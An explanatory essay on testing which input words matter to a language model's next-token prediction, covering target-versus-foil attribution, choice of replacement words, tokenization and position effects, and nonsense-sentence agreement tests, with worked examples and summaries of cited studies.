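# Testing which words matter to a language model by controlled changes of meaning and grammar

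## What it means to say that a word mattered to a prediction

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Most of the models behind today's chatbots are autoregressive, meaning they assign a probability to each possible next token using only the tokens before it. A token is the unit a model reads and predicts, either a word or a piece of one. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

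Attribution explains one of these predictions by giving each input token a score for how much it contributed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions using these scores to diagnose and improve a model, and to detect when it relies on accidental features of its training data. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives more specific examples. An engineer who finds an invented fact in a summary wants to know whether it came from the source document, and a safety researcher wants to know which part of a prompt led to a harmful answer.

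A common way to get the scores is perturbation, which means deliberately changing the input to see how the output changes. For example, a researcher can delete a word, run the model again, and measure how far the prediction moved. This method is appealing largely because it requires no theory of what goes on inside the model. But deleting a word removes both its meaning and its grammatical role, and usually leaves a string that no one would write. A controlled perturbation changes one property of the text, such as meaning or grammar, and keeps the rest as steady as possible.

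### The keys to the cabinet

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used the sentence "The keys to the cabinet ___" in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* to test whether neural networks learn grammar. In the present tense, the next word should be "are", not "is", because an English verb agrees with the head of its subject, which here is "keys". The noun "cabinet" is singular and closer to the verb, but the verb does not agree with it. Linguists call such a noun an agreement attractor.

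Semantics is what the words and the sentence mean. Syntax is how the words are arranged and related grammatically, whatever they mean. "Keys" contributes to both, because it names small metal objects that open locks and is a plural noun at the head of the subject. "Keys" and "cabinet" are content words, like most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. "The" and "to" are function words, which mainly mark grammatical structure.

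A single function word can determine which noun a verb agrees with. After "The toys of the boy" the verb agrees with "toys", whereas after "The toys that the boy" the next verb agrees with "boy". Linzen and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, an older design that reads one word at a time, to predict whether the upcoming verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in 0.83% of cases, while a version that saw only the common nouns was wrong in 4.2%. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, meaning that it differed in number from the subject, the nouns-only version's error rate rose to 46.4%, against roughly 6% for the network that saw every word.

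Transformers, the design behind current models, handle this kind of sentence well. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) reports that the wrong verb form had about 5.6 bits more surprisal than the right one after plural subjects, and that an attractor reduced the gap only slightly. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of a probability, so a difference of 5.6 bits means the wrong form was nearly fifty times less likely than the right one.

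Some notation is needed before going further. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token probabilities:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". At each step the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, or log-probability, because equal proportional changes in probability change it by equal amounts. Halving a probability, whether from 0.60 to 0.30 or from 0.02 to 0.01, lowers its natural logarithm by 0.69. All the sums below use natural logarithms.

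### Taking a word away

The simplest perturbation score subtracts one output from another:

importance of a word = output with the full input − output without the word

The method goes back at least to *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which applied it to networks that label film reviews as positive or negative. The paper scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when that word was erased. A negative score means that the model did better without the word. In one negative review, "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" scored −0.90. It mattered to the model in the sense that it lowered the probability the model gave to the correct label.

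A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, while a review classifier chooses among a handful of labels. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) argue that this larger choice makes a single score hard to interpret. When the model gives "are" a high probability, it is in effect predicting that the next word is a verb, in the present tense, a form of "be" and plural. One score for "keys" combines the evidence for all of these predictions.

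Their remedy is to name an alternative. The target is the token whose prediction one wants to explain, and the foil is the token one compares it with. Here the target is "are" and the foil is "is". The score becomes the change in the gap between them:

effect = [log p(target) − log p(foil)] with the original text − [log p(target) − log p(foil)] with the changed text

Comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" cancels any effect that raises or lowers both in the same proportion. Evidence that some form of "be" comes next favours both about equally, so the comparison mostly reflects evidence about whether the verb should be singular or plural.

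The idea is older than language models. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) takes the terms fact and foil from the philosopher Peter Lipton and illustrates them with an everyday example. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good explanation if the alternative was drinking nothing, but not if the alternative was tea, which would also have quenched his thirst.

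### The example in numbers

The probabilities in this table are illustrative. They come from no actual model, and the arithmetic is the point.

| Text before the blank | p("are") | p("is") | log p("are") − log p("is") | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.79 | |
| The key to the cabinet | 0.08 | 0.62 | −2.05 | 3.84 |
| The clocks to the cabinet | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.52 | 0.27 |

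In the original sentence, "are" is six times as likely as "is", and the logarithm of 6 is 1.79. Replacing "keys" with "key" makes the noun singular but keeps its meaning nearly intact. "Is" then becomes more likely than "are", and the logarithm of the ratio falls to −2.05. The effect is 1.79 − (−2.05) = 3.84, which means that the odds of "are" over "is" fall by a factor of about 46. Replacing "keys" with "clocks" changes the meaning but keeps the noun plural, and the odds fall by a factor of only 1.3. So the choice between "are" and "is" depends heavily on the noun's grammatical number and hardly at all on its meaning.

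The swap from "keys" to "key" has a close precedent in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022). Its "swap-number" intervention flips the subject's grammatical number, and the paper examines the ratio between the probabilities of the plural and the singular verb.

Some of the 0.27 from the swap to "clocks" may come from the oddness of the phrase rather than the change of meaning, because people often write "the keys to the cabinet" but almost never "the clocks to the cabinet." Replacing "keys" with "doors" would have been safer.

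Deleting "keys" instead leaves "The to the cabinet ___". If, again for illustration, the model gives "are" 0.05 and "is" 0.15, the log ratio is −1.10 and the effect is 2.89. The deletion removes the plural marking and any mention of keys, but it also makes the text ungrammatical and leaves the singular "cabinet" as the only noun. We cannot tell from the 2.89 how much each of these changes contributed.

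The score for "are" alone is worse because it makes two different changes look almost equivalent. Deletion lowers the probability of "are" by 0.55, and the swap to "key" lowers it by 0.52. After the swap, the model predicts a singular verb, but after the deletion, four fifths of the probability is on tokens other than "are" and "is". The target-foil score doesn't show this shift to other tokens because it depends only on the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, so the raw probabilities are worth printing next to it.

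### A different question, a different answer

The same text can be used to test a different prediction, with "jingled" as the target and "ticked" as the foil, each treated as a single token. Agreement no longer matters, because these verbs have the same form after singular and plural subjects. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" the model gives "jingled" a probability of 0.004 and "ticked" 0.0001, a log ratio of 3.69. Replacing "keys" with "key" might change the probabilities to 0.002 and 0.0001, which lowers the log ratio by 0.69. This effect is not zero because a single key seldom jingles. Replacing "keys" with "clocks" might change the probabilities to 0.0002 and 0.004, which lowers the log ratio by 6.68.

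The same two swaps in the same sentence now give the opposite ranking, with meaning mattering a great deal and grammatical number rather little. Both results stand because they are answers to different questions.

Yin and Neubig found the same thing in GPT-2, an autoregressive model from 2019, with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" and the prediction "barking". With "crying" as the foil, their method picked out "dog". With "walking" as the foil, it picked out "stop", which makes a verb with unpleasant associations more likely. Without a foil, a method based on gradients (how fast the output changes with small changes in the input) usually gave the highest score to the word just before the blank, here "from", which explains the "-ing" ending but little else about the prediction.

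A word's importance to a prediction always depends on what replaces the word in the comparison and on which question is asked about the output. A better method of measurement would not remove this dependence, because the word has no importance of its own to measure.

### What goes in the word's place

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that calling any part of an input important means comparing the input with a counterfactual one in which something else replaces that part. People often present importance scores without mentioning the counterfactual, but every score depends on one, including scores based on deletion, which is also a choice of replacement.

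Current methods differ in what they put in place of the removed text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes one method that overwrites whole sentences with the end-of-text marker, and another that fills the gap with words predicted by a second language model. The method in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the position but treats its token as unknown, so it could be any token in the vocabulary. These methods can disagree even on the cabinet example. If a second model replaces "keys" with "doors", the preference for "are" will barely change, but if it chooses "door", the preference will probably mostly disappear. Both replacements are fluent English, and a researcher who reported only one result would misjudge how much "keys" mattered.

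Replacing a word with a blank is nearly neutral for models trained to fill in masked tokens, because they have learned to treat a mask as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that autoregressive models have no such trained state. They never learned to treat padding tokens or vectors of zeros as missing information.

Text unlike what a model was trained on is called out-of-distribution input, and the model's output for it may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. "The to the cabinet" is an example. Hase and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and its judgements are then explained by replacing each word with a mask. Every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone mask, which never occurred in training. That output comes largely from the network's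 random starting values and other settings unrelated to sentiment.

Researchers disagree about what is wrong with testing a word's importance by deleting or replacing it. An earlier objection, which Hase and colleagues credit to Hooker and co-authors, is that when performance drops after a deletion, no one can tell whether the lost information or the strangeness of the text caused the drop. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model there is no ambiguity, because someone replaced the words and the prediction changed. They think the real fault is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and get something else. Their reply seems right if the question is whether replacing the word changed the output, but it helps much less in finding out which property of the word was responsible. The older objection still has force there, because the broken sentence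 could also have affected the prediction.

### Which question about the output

There is as much choice in how to measure the output. Nguyen argues that attribution scores in generative models "carry no fixed meaning" until someone states what they explain. In one experiment, he put 120 factual questions to a model called OLMoE and computed separate attribution scores for each answer token's logit, log-probability and probability. Although all three describe the same token in the same context, the rankings of the prompt tokens agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. The experiment used one gradient method and mainly one model, so the exact figures may not hold for other methods or models.

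A foil removes part of this problem. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a normalising term that is the same for every token in the vocabulary. Subtracting the foil's log-probability from the target's cancels this term, so the result equals the difference between their logits.

The choice of which words can receive a score also matters. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words already written explain much of why the model predicted "noir" next, but the meaning came from "black". In the OLMoE experiment, the model's own earlier words took 29% of the total score and the user's question took 25%. A reader who took those figures as a measure of the prompt's importance might conclude that the question hardly counted.

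Attribution can help with debugging once the question is clearly defined. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the target-foil idea to mistakes on standard benchmarks, using a method that traces the score back through the network instead of deleting words. One prompt was a request for a travel itinerary without commas. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote a comma where " and" would have followed the rule. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in this model, but it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

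Tan and colleagues kept a failure only if replacing the wrong token with the foil corrected the answer and the case met some other conditions. Between 17% and 41% of the failures qualified, depending on the benchmark. Among those, the scores alone helped explain most mistakes in following instructions, acting as an agent and writing code, but many of the mathematical mistakes stayed unexplained.

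### Convincing and correct explanations

Most readers would accept an attribution map that highlights only "keys", because it matches what they know about English. A program that just parsed the sentence and highlighted the subject would produce the same map without running the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning.

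They also warn against testing faithfulness by asking people. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings, they would not need the explanation. Yin and Neubig's user study shows that people can find one kind of explanation much more useful than another while performing about the same with both. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two tokens GPT-2 had preferred. The students called plain erasure scores useful 46.5% of the time and target-foil erasure scores 64.9% of the time. Their accuracy was 63.1% with plain erasure scores, 64.6% with target-foil scores, and 61.4% with no explanation.

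Perturbation has the advantage that its scores come from the model's own outputs rather than from anyone's sense of what looks right, but this does not guarantee that the scores are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg note that erasure tests rely on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. In "Both keys to the cabinet ___", "both" and "keys" each signal a plural, so the signal remains if either word is deleted. Each word could therefore score close to zero even though the model relied on number throughout. Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, are one response to this problem.

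Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful, and they propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and kind of input. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can check it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

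Even with a clean swap, an effect of 3.84 for "key" would show only that the model's choice of verb in this sentence depends on the number of that noun, not how it depends on it. Tan and colleagues point out that similar behaviour can have different causes inside a model. In the cabinet sentence, a model that identifies the subject and a model that makes the verb agree with the first noun would give the same result. Telling them apart requires another sentence, such as "Behind the doors the key ___", where the first noun is not the subject.

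## Rules for designing a controlled change of wording

The swap from "keys" to "key" is easy because English marks the plural with one letter and the rest of the sentence can stay the same. Most sentences are harder to change cleanly, so a researcher who wants hundreds of test sentences needs rules for making them. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) lists 17 challenges in explaining the output of autoregressive models, of which six concern the test sentences, four the explanations and seven the evaluation. Its main proposal is a benchmark, a shared collection of test sentences in which linguists have changed the meaning, the syntax or a grammatical feature such as number in a planned way. The designers would know which word they had changed and why, so they would know roughly what a good explanation should highlight.

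As of December 2026, no one appears to have built the full benchmark, though several datasets cover parts of it. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) probably come closest in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They collected 29,000 samples of real text and checked whether attribution methods highlight the subject when a model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. Their test covers only grammar and doesn't include changed versions of the sentences. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses 2,000 specially assembled passages to check whether attribution scores fall on the part containing the evidence. *GECOBench* (2024) controls the gender of the words in its texts. *LIBERTy* (2026) changes whole concepts, so it tests explanations based on concepts rather than single words.

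The results from Arras and colleagues suggest why a broader benchmark would be useful. On the small version of GPT-2, a method called ALTI-Logit placed the subject among the two highest-scoring tokens 87% of the time, compared with about 70% for another method, AttnLRP. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP did better, at 88% compared with 69% for ALTI-Logit. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference.

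### Choosing the prediction and the decisive word

The design starts with choosing the next token to explain. Amara and colleagues call a next token explainable if some of the earlier words strongly influence it. If none of them does, any attribution map is about as good as any other. They would often leave out function words such as determiners, because these depend little on the earlier words. This seems too broad as a rule for all function words, since "herself" in "Katherine can't help herself" depends heavily on the name. A better filter is to keep a next token only if one can name a foil that some earlier word makes unlikely.

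The decisive word is the earlier word that the prediction depends on most. Amara and colleagues want it to be both necessary and sufficient for the prediction. In their example, "My grandmother is a loving individual, however she also tends to be", the decisive word is "loving", and they replace it with "strict". Because "however" signals a contrast, the model should give "strict" a higher probability than "kind" as the next word in the original sentence, and a lower one after the replacement.

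The prediction depends on "loving" and "however" together. If "and" replaces "however", the model should predict a word that agrees with "loving", such as "kind". A researcher who marked only "loving" as the right answer would therefore penalise an attribution method for correctly giving "however" a high score.

It is probably best to have a person choose the decisive word and then check that changing it affects the model's output. Amara and colleagues would leave the choice to linguists, perhaps with help from a trained network, but a linguist's choice reflects how people read the sentence, which may not be how the model processes it. The alternative is to try many changes on the model and keep the word with the largest effect. This guarantees that the model depends on the word, but it favours attribution methods that work by perturbation, because the correct answer then comes from the same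 kind of measurement as their scores.

### Choosing the replacement

Amara and colleagues encourage researchers to change a single token so that it is clear which word caused the effect. Freer rewriting introduces several possible causes. *LIME-LLM* (2026) warns that unconstrained paraphrasing often changes syntax, word choice and tone at the same time.

The next decision is how different the new word should be. Language models represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words used in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. These vectors form an embedding space, and the distance d between two of them roughly measures how much the words differ. For a small change of meaning, Amara and colleagues accept a replacement only if d < r_max, where r_max is a maximum distance chosen beforehand. For a large change, they require d > r_min.

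Amara and colleagues give the example "My sister went to the park and saw a", in which "school" or "basement" replaces "park". All three nouns fit the grammar, and "school" is presumably the nearer replacement. They admit that the two limits, r_min and r_max, are subjective, and ask researchers to justify them before picking words. It also makes sense to set r_min at least as high as r_max. Otherwise, the same replacement could count as both a small change and a large one.

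A more serious problem is that distance reflects how people use words more than what the words mean. "Happy" and "sad" are opposites, but both appear next to "person", "feeling" and "day". In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) compared synonym pairs with antonym pairs in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). By the middle layers of all three models, antonyms were about as similar to each other as synonyms were.

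Diera and Scherp trained a simple classifier on Llama's internal activations, and it recognised up to 98% of the antonym pairs. The models therefore contain information about which words are antonyms, but the distance between words doesn't reveal it. A search for near neighbours of "loving" could return "hateful", leading the researcher to make a large change while intending a small one. It is safer to take replacements from a dictionary that lists synonyms and antonyms, such as WordNet (the source of Diera and Scherp's word pairs), and to have a person read every sentence.

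Distance also does not depend on the prediction being tested. Replacing "park" with "school" should matter little if the target is "boy" and the foil is "girl", but a lot if they are "duck" and "teacher". The limits r_max and r_min control how far the word moves in the embedding space, so the experimenter has to judge separately how large an effect to expect.

### Saying in advance what should happen

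Before the experiment, the researcher should judge how much the change of wording ought to affect both the prediction and the explanation. Amara and colleagues expect the prediction to change a lot when a word with a very different meaning replaces the decisive word, and little when only the syntax differs. For example, "After dinner, they are not" and "After dinner, none of them is" should both lead the model to predict "hungry", and the negation should be equally important in both. They call this kind of comparison coherency, and they also used it to evaluate SyntaxShap, their own attribution method.

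They also concede that there is no agreed threshold for a large or a small change. Comparing a target with a foil can remove the need for one. In the grandmother sentence, log p("strict") − log p("kind") should be positive after "loving" and negative after "strict", so we can check for a change of sign. A change of wording that should have no effect still needs a limit, such as a tenth of the effect of the meaning swap.

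The target and foil should stay the same for both versions of the sentence. Otherwise the explanation may change only because it explains a different word. This can happen even with identical wording if the program picks the next token at random.

Interpreting an attribution score requires first checking whether the model's output changed. If replacing "loving" with "strict" doesn't change the output, the model may not be using that word, and a low attribution score for it could be correct. A low score counts against the attribution method only if the output changed as expected.

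### Length, position and split words

Swapping a word should change the explanation's scores by changing the model's prediction. Amara and colleagues call this the indirect effect of a perturbation. A swap that changes the number of tokens or their positions also has a direct effect on the scores, even if the prediction stays the same.

Their own dinner example has this problem. "After dinner, they are not" has six tokens, including the comma, and "After dinner, none of them is" has seven. If a method divides a fixed total score among the tokens, the average share falls from about 17% to 14%. The negation also moves from the last position to the fourth. Gradient scores are often higher for the word just before the blank, as Yin and Neubig found, so "not" could score higher than "none" for reasons unrelated to negation.

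Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, measured how much explanation methods favour certain positions in a text. They trained two BERT-type classifiers on artificial sequences of 20 tokens, including random strings of full stops and commas. The labels were random, so there was nothing to learn, and an unbiased method would have given its top score to every position about equally often. On the strings of full stops and commas, plain gradient scores for one of the models, ModernBERT, had a position bias of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the results, had a bias of 0.07.

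These classifiers read the whole text at once, so their exact biases may not carry over to autoregressive models. But autoregressive models may have similar ones, since Kamp and colleagues cite earlier work in which large language models attended strongly to the first tokens regardless of their meaning.

The simplest remedy is to replace one word with another and leave everything else where it was. Where that is impossible, a researcher can make a control sentence by adding a phrase that should not matter, such as "as usual", and that is as long as the phrase being tested. The control shows how much the scores change just because words were added.

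Swapping even one word can change the number of tokens in the input, because a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, often splits less common words. In an example from Amara and colleagues, "My grandpa went to Himalayas and saw a", the tokenizer splits "grandpa" into "grand" and "pa", and "Himalayas" into "Himal" and "ayas". If "park" is a single token, replacing "Himalayas" with it shortens the input by one token and moves every later token one position earlier.

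The experimenter also has to decide how to combine the scores of a word's pieces. Amara and colleagues suggest averaging them. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds them, which keeps its word scores consistent with the total over all tokens. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose that "Himal" scores 0.30, "ayas" 0.10 and "saw" 0.25. "Himalayas" ranks above "saw" if the scores of its pieces are added (0.40), but below it if they are averaged (0.20). Adding is better for scores that sum to the model's output, because averaging loses part of the total.

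Treating the whole word as one unit from the start is cleaner still, and Amara and colleagues also propose this for methods based on Shapley values. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes software that allows this and gives another reason for it. Changing only the token "Palm" in the name of a Florida city would produce an unlikely city name, and the model might respond to that oddness. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool that lets users group words into units they choose.

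A tokenizer may split the target word too. Of two studies that compare language models with brain activity, *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) averages the model's loss over all the pieces of the next word, while *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) generally explains only the first piece. The first piece of "Himalayas" nearly identifies the word, but if a tokenizer splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending", the first piece could begin hundreds of words. The easiest solution in a designed test is to choose targets and foils that are single tokens.

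### What the answer key leaves out

A researcher can tell from a well-made pair of sentences that the decisive word should score high, but not what the other words should score. Amara and colleagues suggest comparing the decisive words and the remaining words separately.

Arras and colleagues found that on Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP usually ranked the subject among the top two tokens, but only 39% of the total positive score fell on it. The other 61% could be error, or the model could be using other words that hint at whether the subject is singular or plural. When the researchers counted every positive score outside the subject as a mistake, most methods did worse than random scores, and they concluded that the assumption behind this measure was wrong.

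In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) made a similarly strong assumption. They gave four open models pairs of prompts that differed in a few marked words, and measured the perplexity of each token, which rises as the token's probability falls. They assumed that if the models relied on the right cues, nearly all of the difference in perplexity between two prompts would fall on the marked words. In two tests of grammar and word choice, the marked words accounted for at most half of the difference. Prins and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use other cues.

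The result doesn't establish this, though it may be true. An autoregressive model computes the probability of every later token from text that includes the marked word, so some of the difference would appear at later tokens even if the model used the marked word exactly as a linguist would want.

### Meaning is easier to change alone than grammar

Replacing "park" with "basement" changes a sentence's meaning but keeps all its grammatical relations. Changing the grammar while keeping the meaning is much harder. In an example from Amara and colleagues, "them" replaces "their friends" in "The students saw their friends after class". This swaps a noun phrase for a pronoun, but it also removes the information that these people were friends and shortens the sentence by a word, which directly affects the scores.

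Moving an adverb, or exchanging two adjectives that describe the same noun, might keep the meaning, but even these changes need care. "She quickly agreed to leave" and "She agreed to leave quickly" contain the same words but describe different events. Changing "keys" to "key" isn't purely grammatical either, as its small effect on "jingled" showed.

If replacing "their friends" with "them" in "The students saw their friends after class" has no effect on a model's prediction, then probably neither the grammatical change nor the lost information mattered much. If the prediction changes, either could be responsible. Testing "The students saw those people after class" helps to separate the two, because it also drops the friendship but keeps a full noun phrase. If "those people" changes the output about as much as "them" does, the switch to a pronoun is probably not the cause. Two-by-two designs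 apply the same idea systematically by combining each version of the meaning with each version of the grammar.

### Whether meaning and grammar can be separated at all

One could object that carefully separating changes of grammar from changes of meaning is wasted effort, because no change is ever purely one or the other. Linguists have argued for decades about how separate the two are. Noam Chomsky and others in the generative tradition treat syntax as largely autonomous, while functionalists such as Adele Goldberg, William Croft and Alan Cruse regard grammar and meaning as very hard to separate.

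Some evidence suggests that meaning and grammar are entangled in language models. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) trained small models on an ordinary dataset, on a version with the syntax removed, and on a version without the usual information about which words occur alongside each verb. It then tested what the models had learned about verb meanings. It concludes that language models learn what a verb means partly from the grammatical structures it appears in, which is called syntactic bootstrapping. If that is right, swapping one verb for another may disturb both meaning and grammar.

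Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found a partial separation in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They used roughly 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also had a paraphrase of each original sentence. To isolate the grammar of a sentence, they averaged the model's internal vectors for other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, which gave a vector S. To isolate the meaning, they averaged the vectors for its translations into six languages, which gave a vector T. Then they removed from the sentence's own vector X the part that points in the direction of S:

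X − (X · S / |S|²) S

Removing the meaning vector T barely reduced the similarity between sentences with the same grammar, but removing the grammar vector S made paraphrases noticeably less similar, especially in the middle layers. A similar asymmetry arises in designing test sentences, where changing the meaning affects the grammar less than changing the grammar affects the meaning.

Their other measurements complicate this picture:

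| What they removed | Classifier names the grammatical pattern | Correct paraphrase is among the three nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning (T) | 85% | 66% |
| Grammar (S) | 10% | 90% |

These figures are for the best layer in each case. Here the separation works in both directions, and removing the grammar makes paraphrases slightly easier to find. So the asymmetry inside the model depends on how you measure it. The sentences had at most ten words, and S and T together accounted for no more than about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues did not test the effect on the model's next-word predictions.

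*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) supports the same conclusion in a much smaller model, Pythia 410M. The test was to find a sentence's paraphrase among 70 sentences that shared only the original's grammar, and to find a grammatical match among 70 sentences that shared only the original's meaning. The paper reports strong evidence that the model keeps information about meaning and grammar in separate parts of its internal representation.

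A controlled change can be useful even if it does not fully separate grammar from meaning, as long as the contrast is limited and the researcher states it openly. In the cabinet example, the researcher can say that one text has a plural noun and mentions several keys, while the other has a singular noun and mentions only one. The comparison shows how the model responds to these differences together, and no one has to decide whether number belongs to syntax or to meaning.

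Nguyen similarly asks researchers who use attribution in general to state the model score they explain, what they hold fixed, which output they explain, how the model generates it, and which tokens can receive an attribution score. For a controlled swap, researchers also need to list the properties that differ between the two texts.

This reply works for single comparisons, but the objection still largely applies to a larger aim of Amara and colleagues, who hope to describe attribution methods by their robustness to syntactic or semantic changes in general. They concede that no benchmark could cover every possible change, and a method that gives stable scores when an adverb moves may still give unstable ones when a pronoun replaces a noun. A result about the number of the subject should therefore be reported as a result about subject number, because only many such results together could support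 a claim about syntax.

### A checklist for a new sentence

1. Name the target and the foil, and check that each is a single token.
2. Mark every earlier word that could help decide between them, including words like "however".
3. Replace one marked word in place. Keep its grammatical form, or name the grammatical feature that changes.
4. Check that the old and new words have the same number of tokens. If they don't, add a control sentence with the same change in length.
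5. Read both versions aloud, and write down any other difference in meaning, grammar or naturalness.
6. Before running the model, write down which way the gap between target and foil should move, and which words should score high in each version.
7. Look at the output first. If it doesn't move as expected, report that, and don't use the pair to judge an attribution method.
8. Repeat the test with several other replacements that share the intended difference but have different side effects.

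## Nonsense sentences that keep their grammar

A more drastic test than replacing "keys" with "clocks" is to replace every content word in the sentence and keep the grammar. The idea goes back to Noam Chomsky, who in 1957 gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence. If a model can still choose the right verb form in a sentence like this, it probably isn't relying on the meanings of the words or on which words usually appear together.

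Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They worried that a network in the earlier agreement experiment by Linzen and colleagues could use meaning rather than grammar. For example, it could choose "bark" in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" just because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. It was also unclear whether ordinary language models learn agreement at all, because Linzen's best network had been trained specifically on the number of the verb. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that networks trained only to predict the next word did worse, with an error rate of 6.78%.

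### How the swap works

Gulordava and colleagues took sentences in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian from treebanks, which are collections of real sentences with their grammatical structure marked. In each sentence, two words have to agree in number and at least three other words stand between them. The researchers replaced every noun, verb, adjective, adverb, name and numeral with a random word that had the same part of speech and inflection. They left function words and punctuation in place.

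"It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The last verb has to be singular in both versions because its subject is "it". The model reads everything before that verb and is correct if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find". Guessing would be right half the time. Each original sentence had nine nonsense versions.

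The main model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that can carry information across many words. Gulordava and colleagues compared it with three simpler predictors. The first always chose the verb form that was more common in the training text. The second, a 5-gram model, used counts of word sequences up to five words long. The third was an LSTM limited to five words at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the original sentences, then for the nonsense sentences.

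| Language | Original sentences | More common form | 5-gram counts | Five-word LSTM | Full LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 54.6 / 54.1 | 63.9 / 52.8 | 81.8 / 78.0 | 92.1 / 85.5 |
| English | 41 | 65.9 / 42.5 | 63.4 / 43.4 | 70.2 / 58.2 | 81.0 / 74.1 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 67.8 / 63.1 | 72.1 / 61.7 | 90.9 / 77.5 | 94.7 / 80.8 |
| Russian | 442 | 60.2 / 54.0 | 73.5 / 56.8 | 91.5 / 85.7 | 96.1 / 88.8 |

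On the nonsense sentences, the 5-gram model did about as well as always choosing the more common form, which suggests that memorised phrases no longer helped after the swap. The full LSTM still chose correctly 74% to 89% of the time, so it must have learned something about grammatical number that carries over to word combinations it had almost certainly never seen.

It is less clear how far this knowledge extends across a sentence. In Hebrew and Russian, the LSTM limited to a five-word window came within about three percentage points of the full LSTM on nonsense sentences. Two agreeing words with exactly three words between them fit inside that window, so many of these sentences may not have required a long memory. In English, the difference was larger, at 16 points.

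### What the gap measures

The LSTM's accuracy fell by 6.6 points in Italian, 6.9 in English, 13.9 in Hebrew and 7.3 in Russian when the content words no longer fit together. Such a drop can have several causes, so these figures don't measure the share of the model's success that depends on meaning.

Gulordava and colleagues gave the Italian sentences to native speakers, who chose the right form 94.5% of the time in the originals and 88.4% of the time in the nonsense versions. Their accuracy fell by 6.1 points, almost as much as the LSTM's. Native speakers know how Italian agreement works, so a drop of this size can't by itself show that a model lacks grammar.

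Some answers counted as errors are grammatical. The Italian nonsense phrase *orto di regolamenti davvero pedonale* is supposed to mean "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", with a singular adjective. Both the speakers and the model preferred the plural, which gives the equally grammatical "orchard of truly pedestrian rules". In a normal sentence, the meaning would usually show which noun the adjective describes. Here it doesn't, yet the answer key accepts only the singular.

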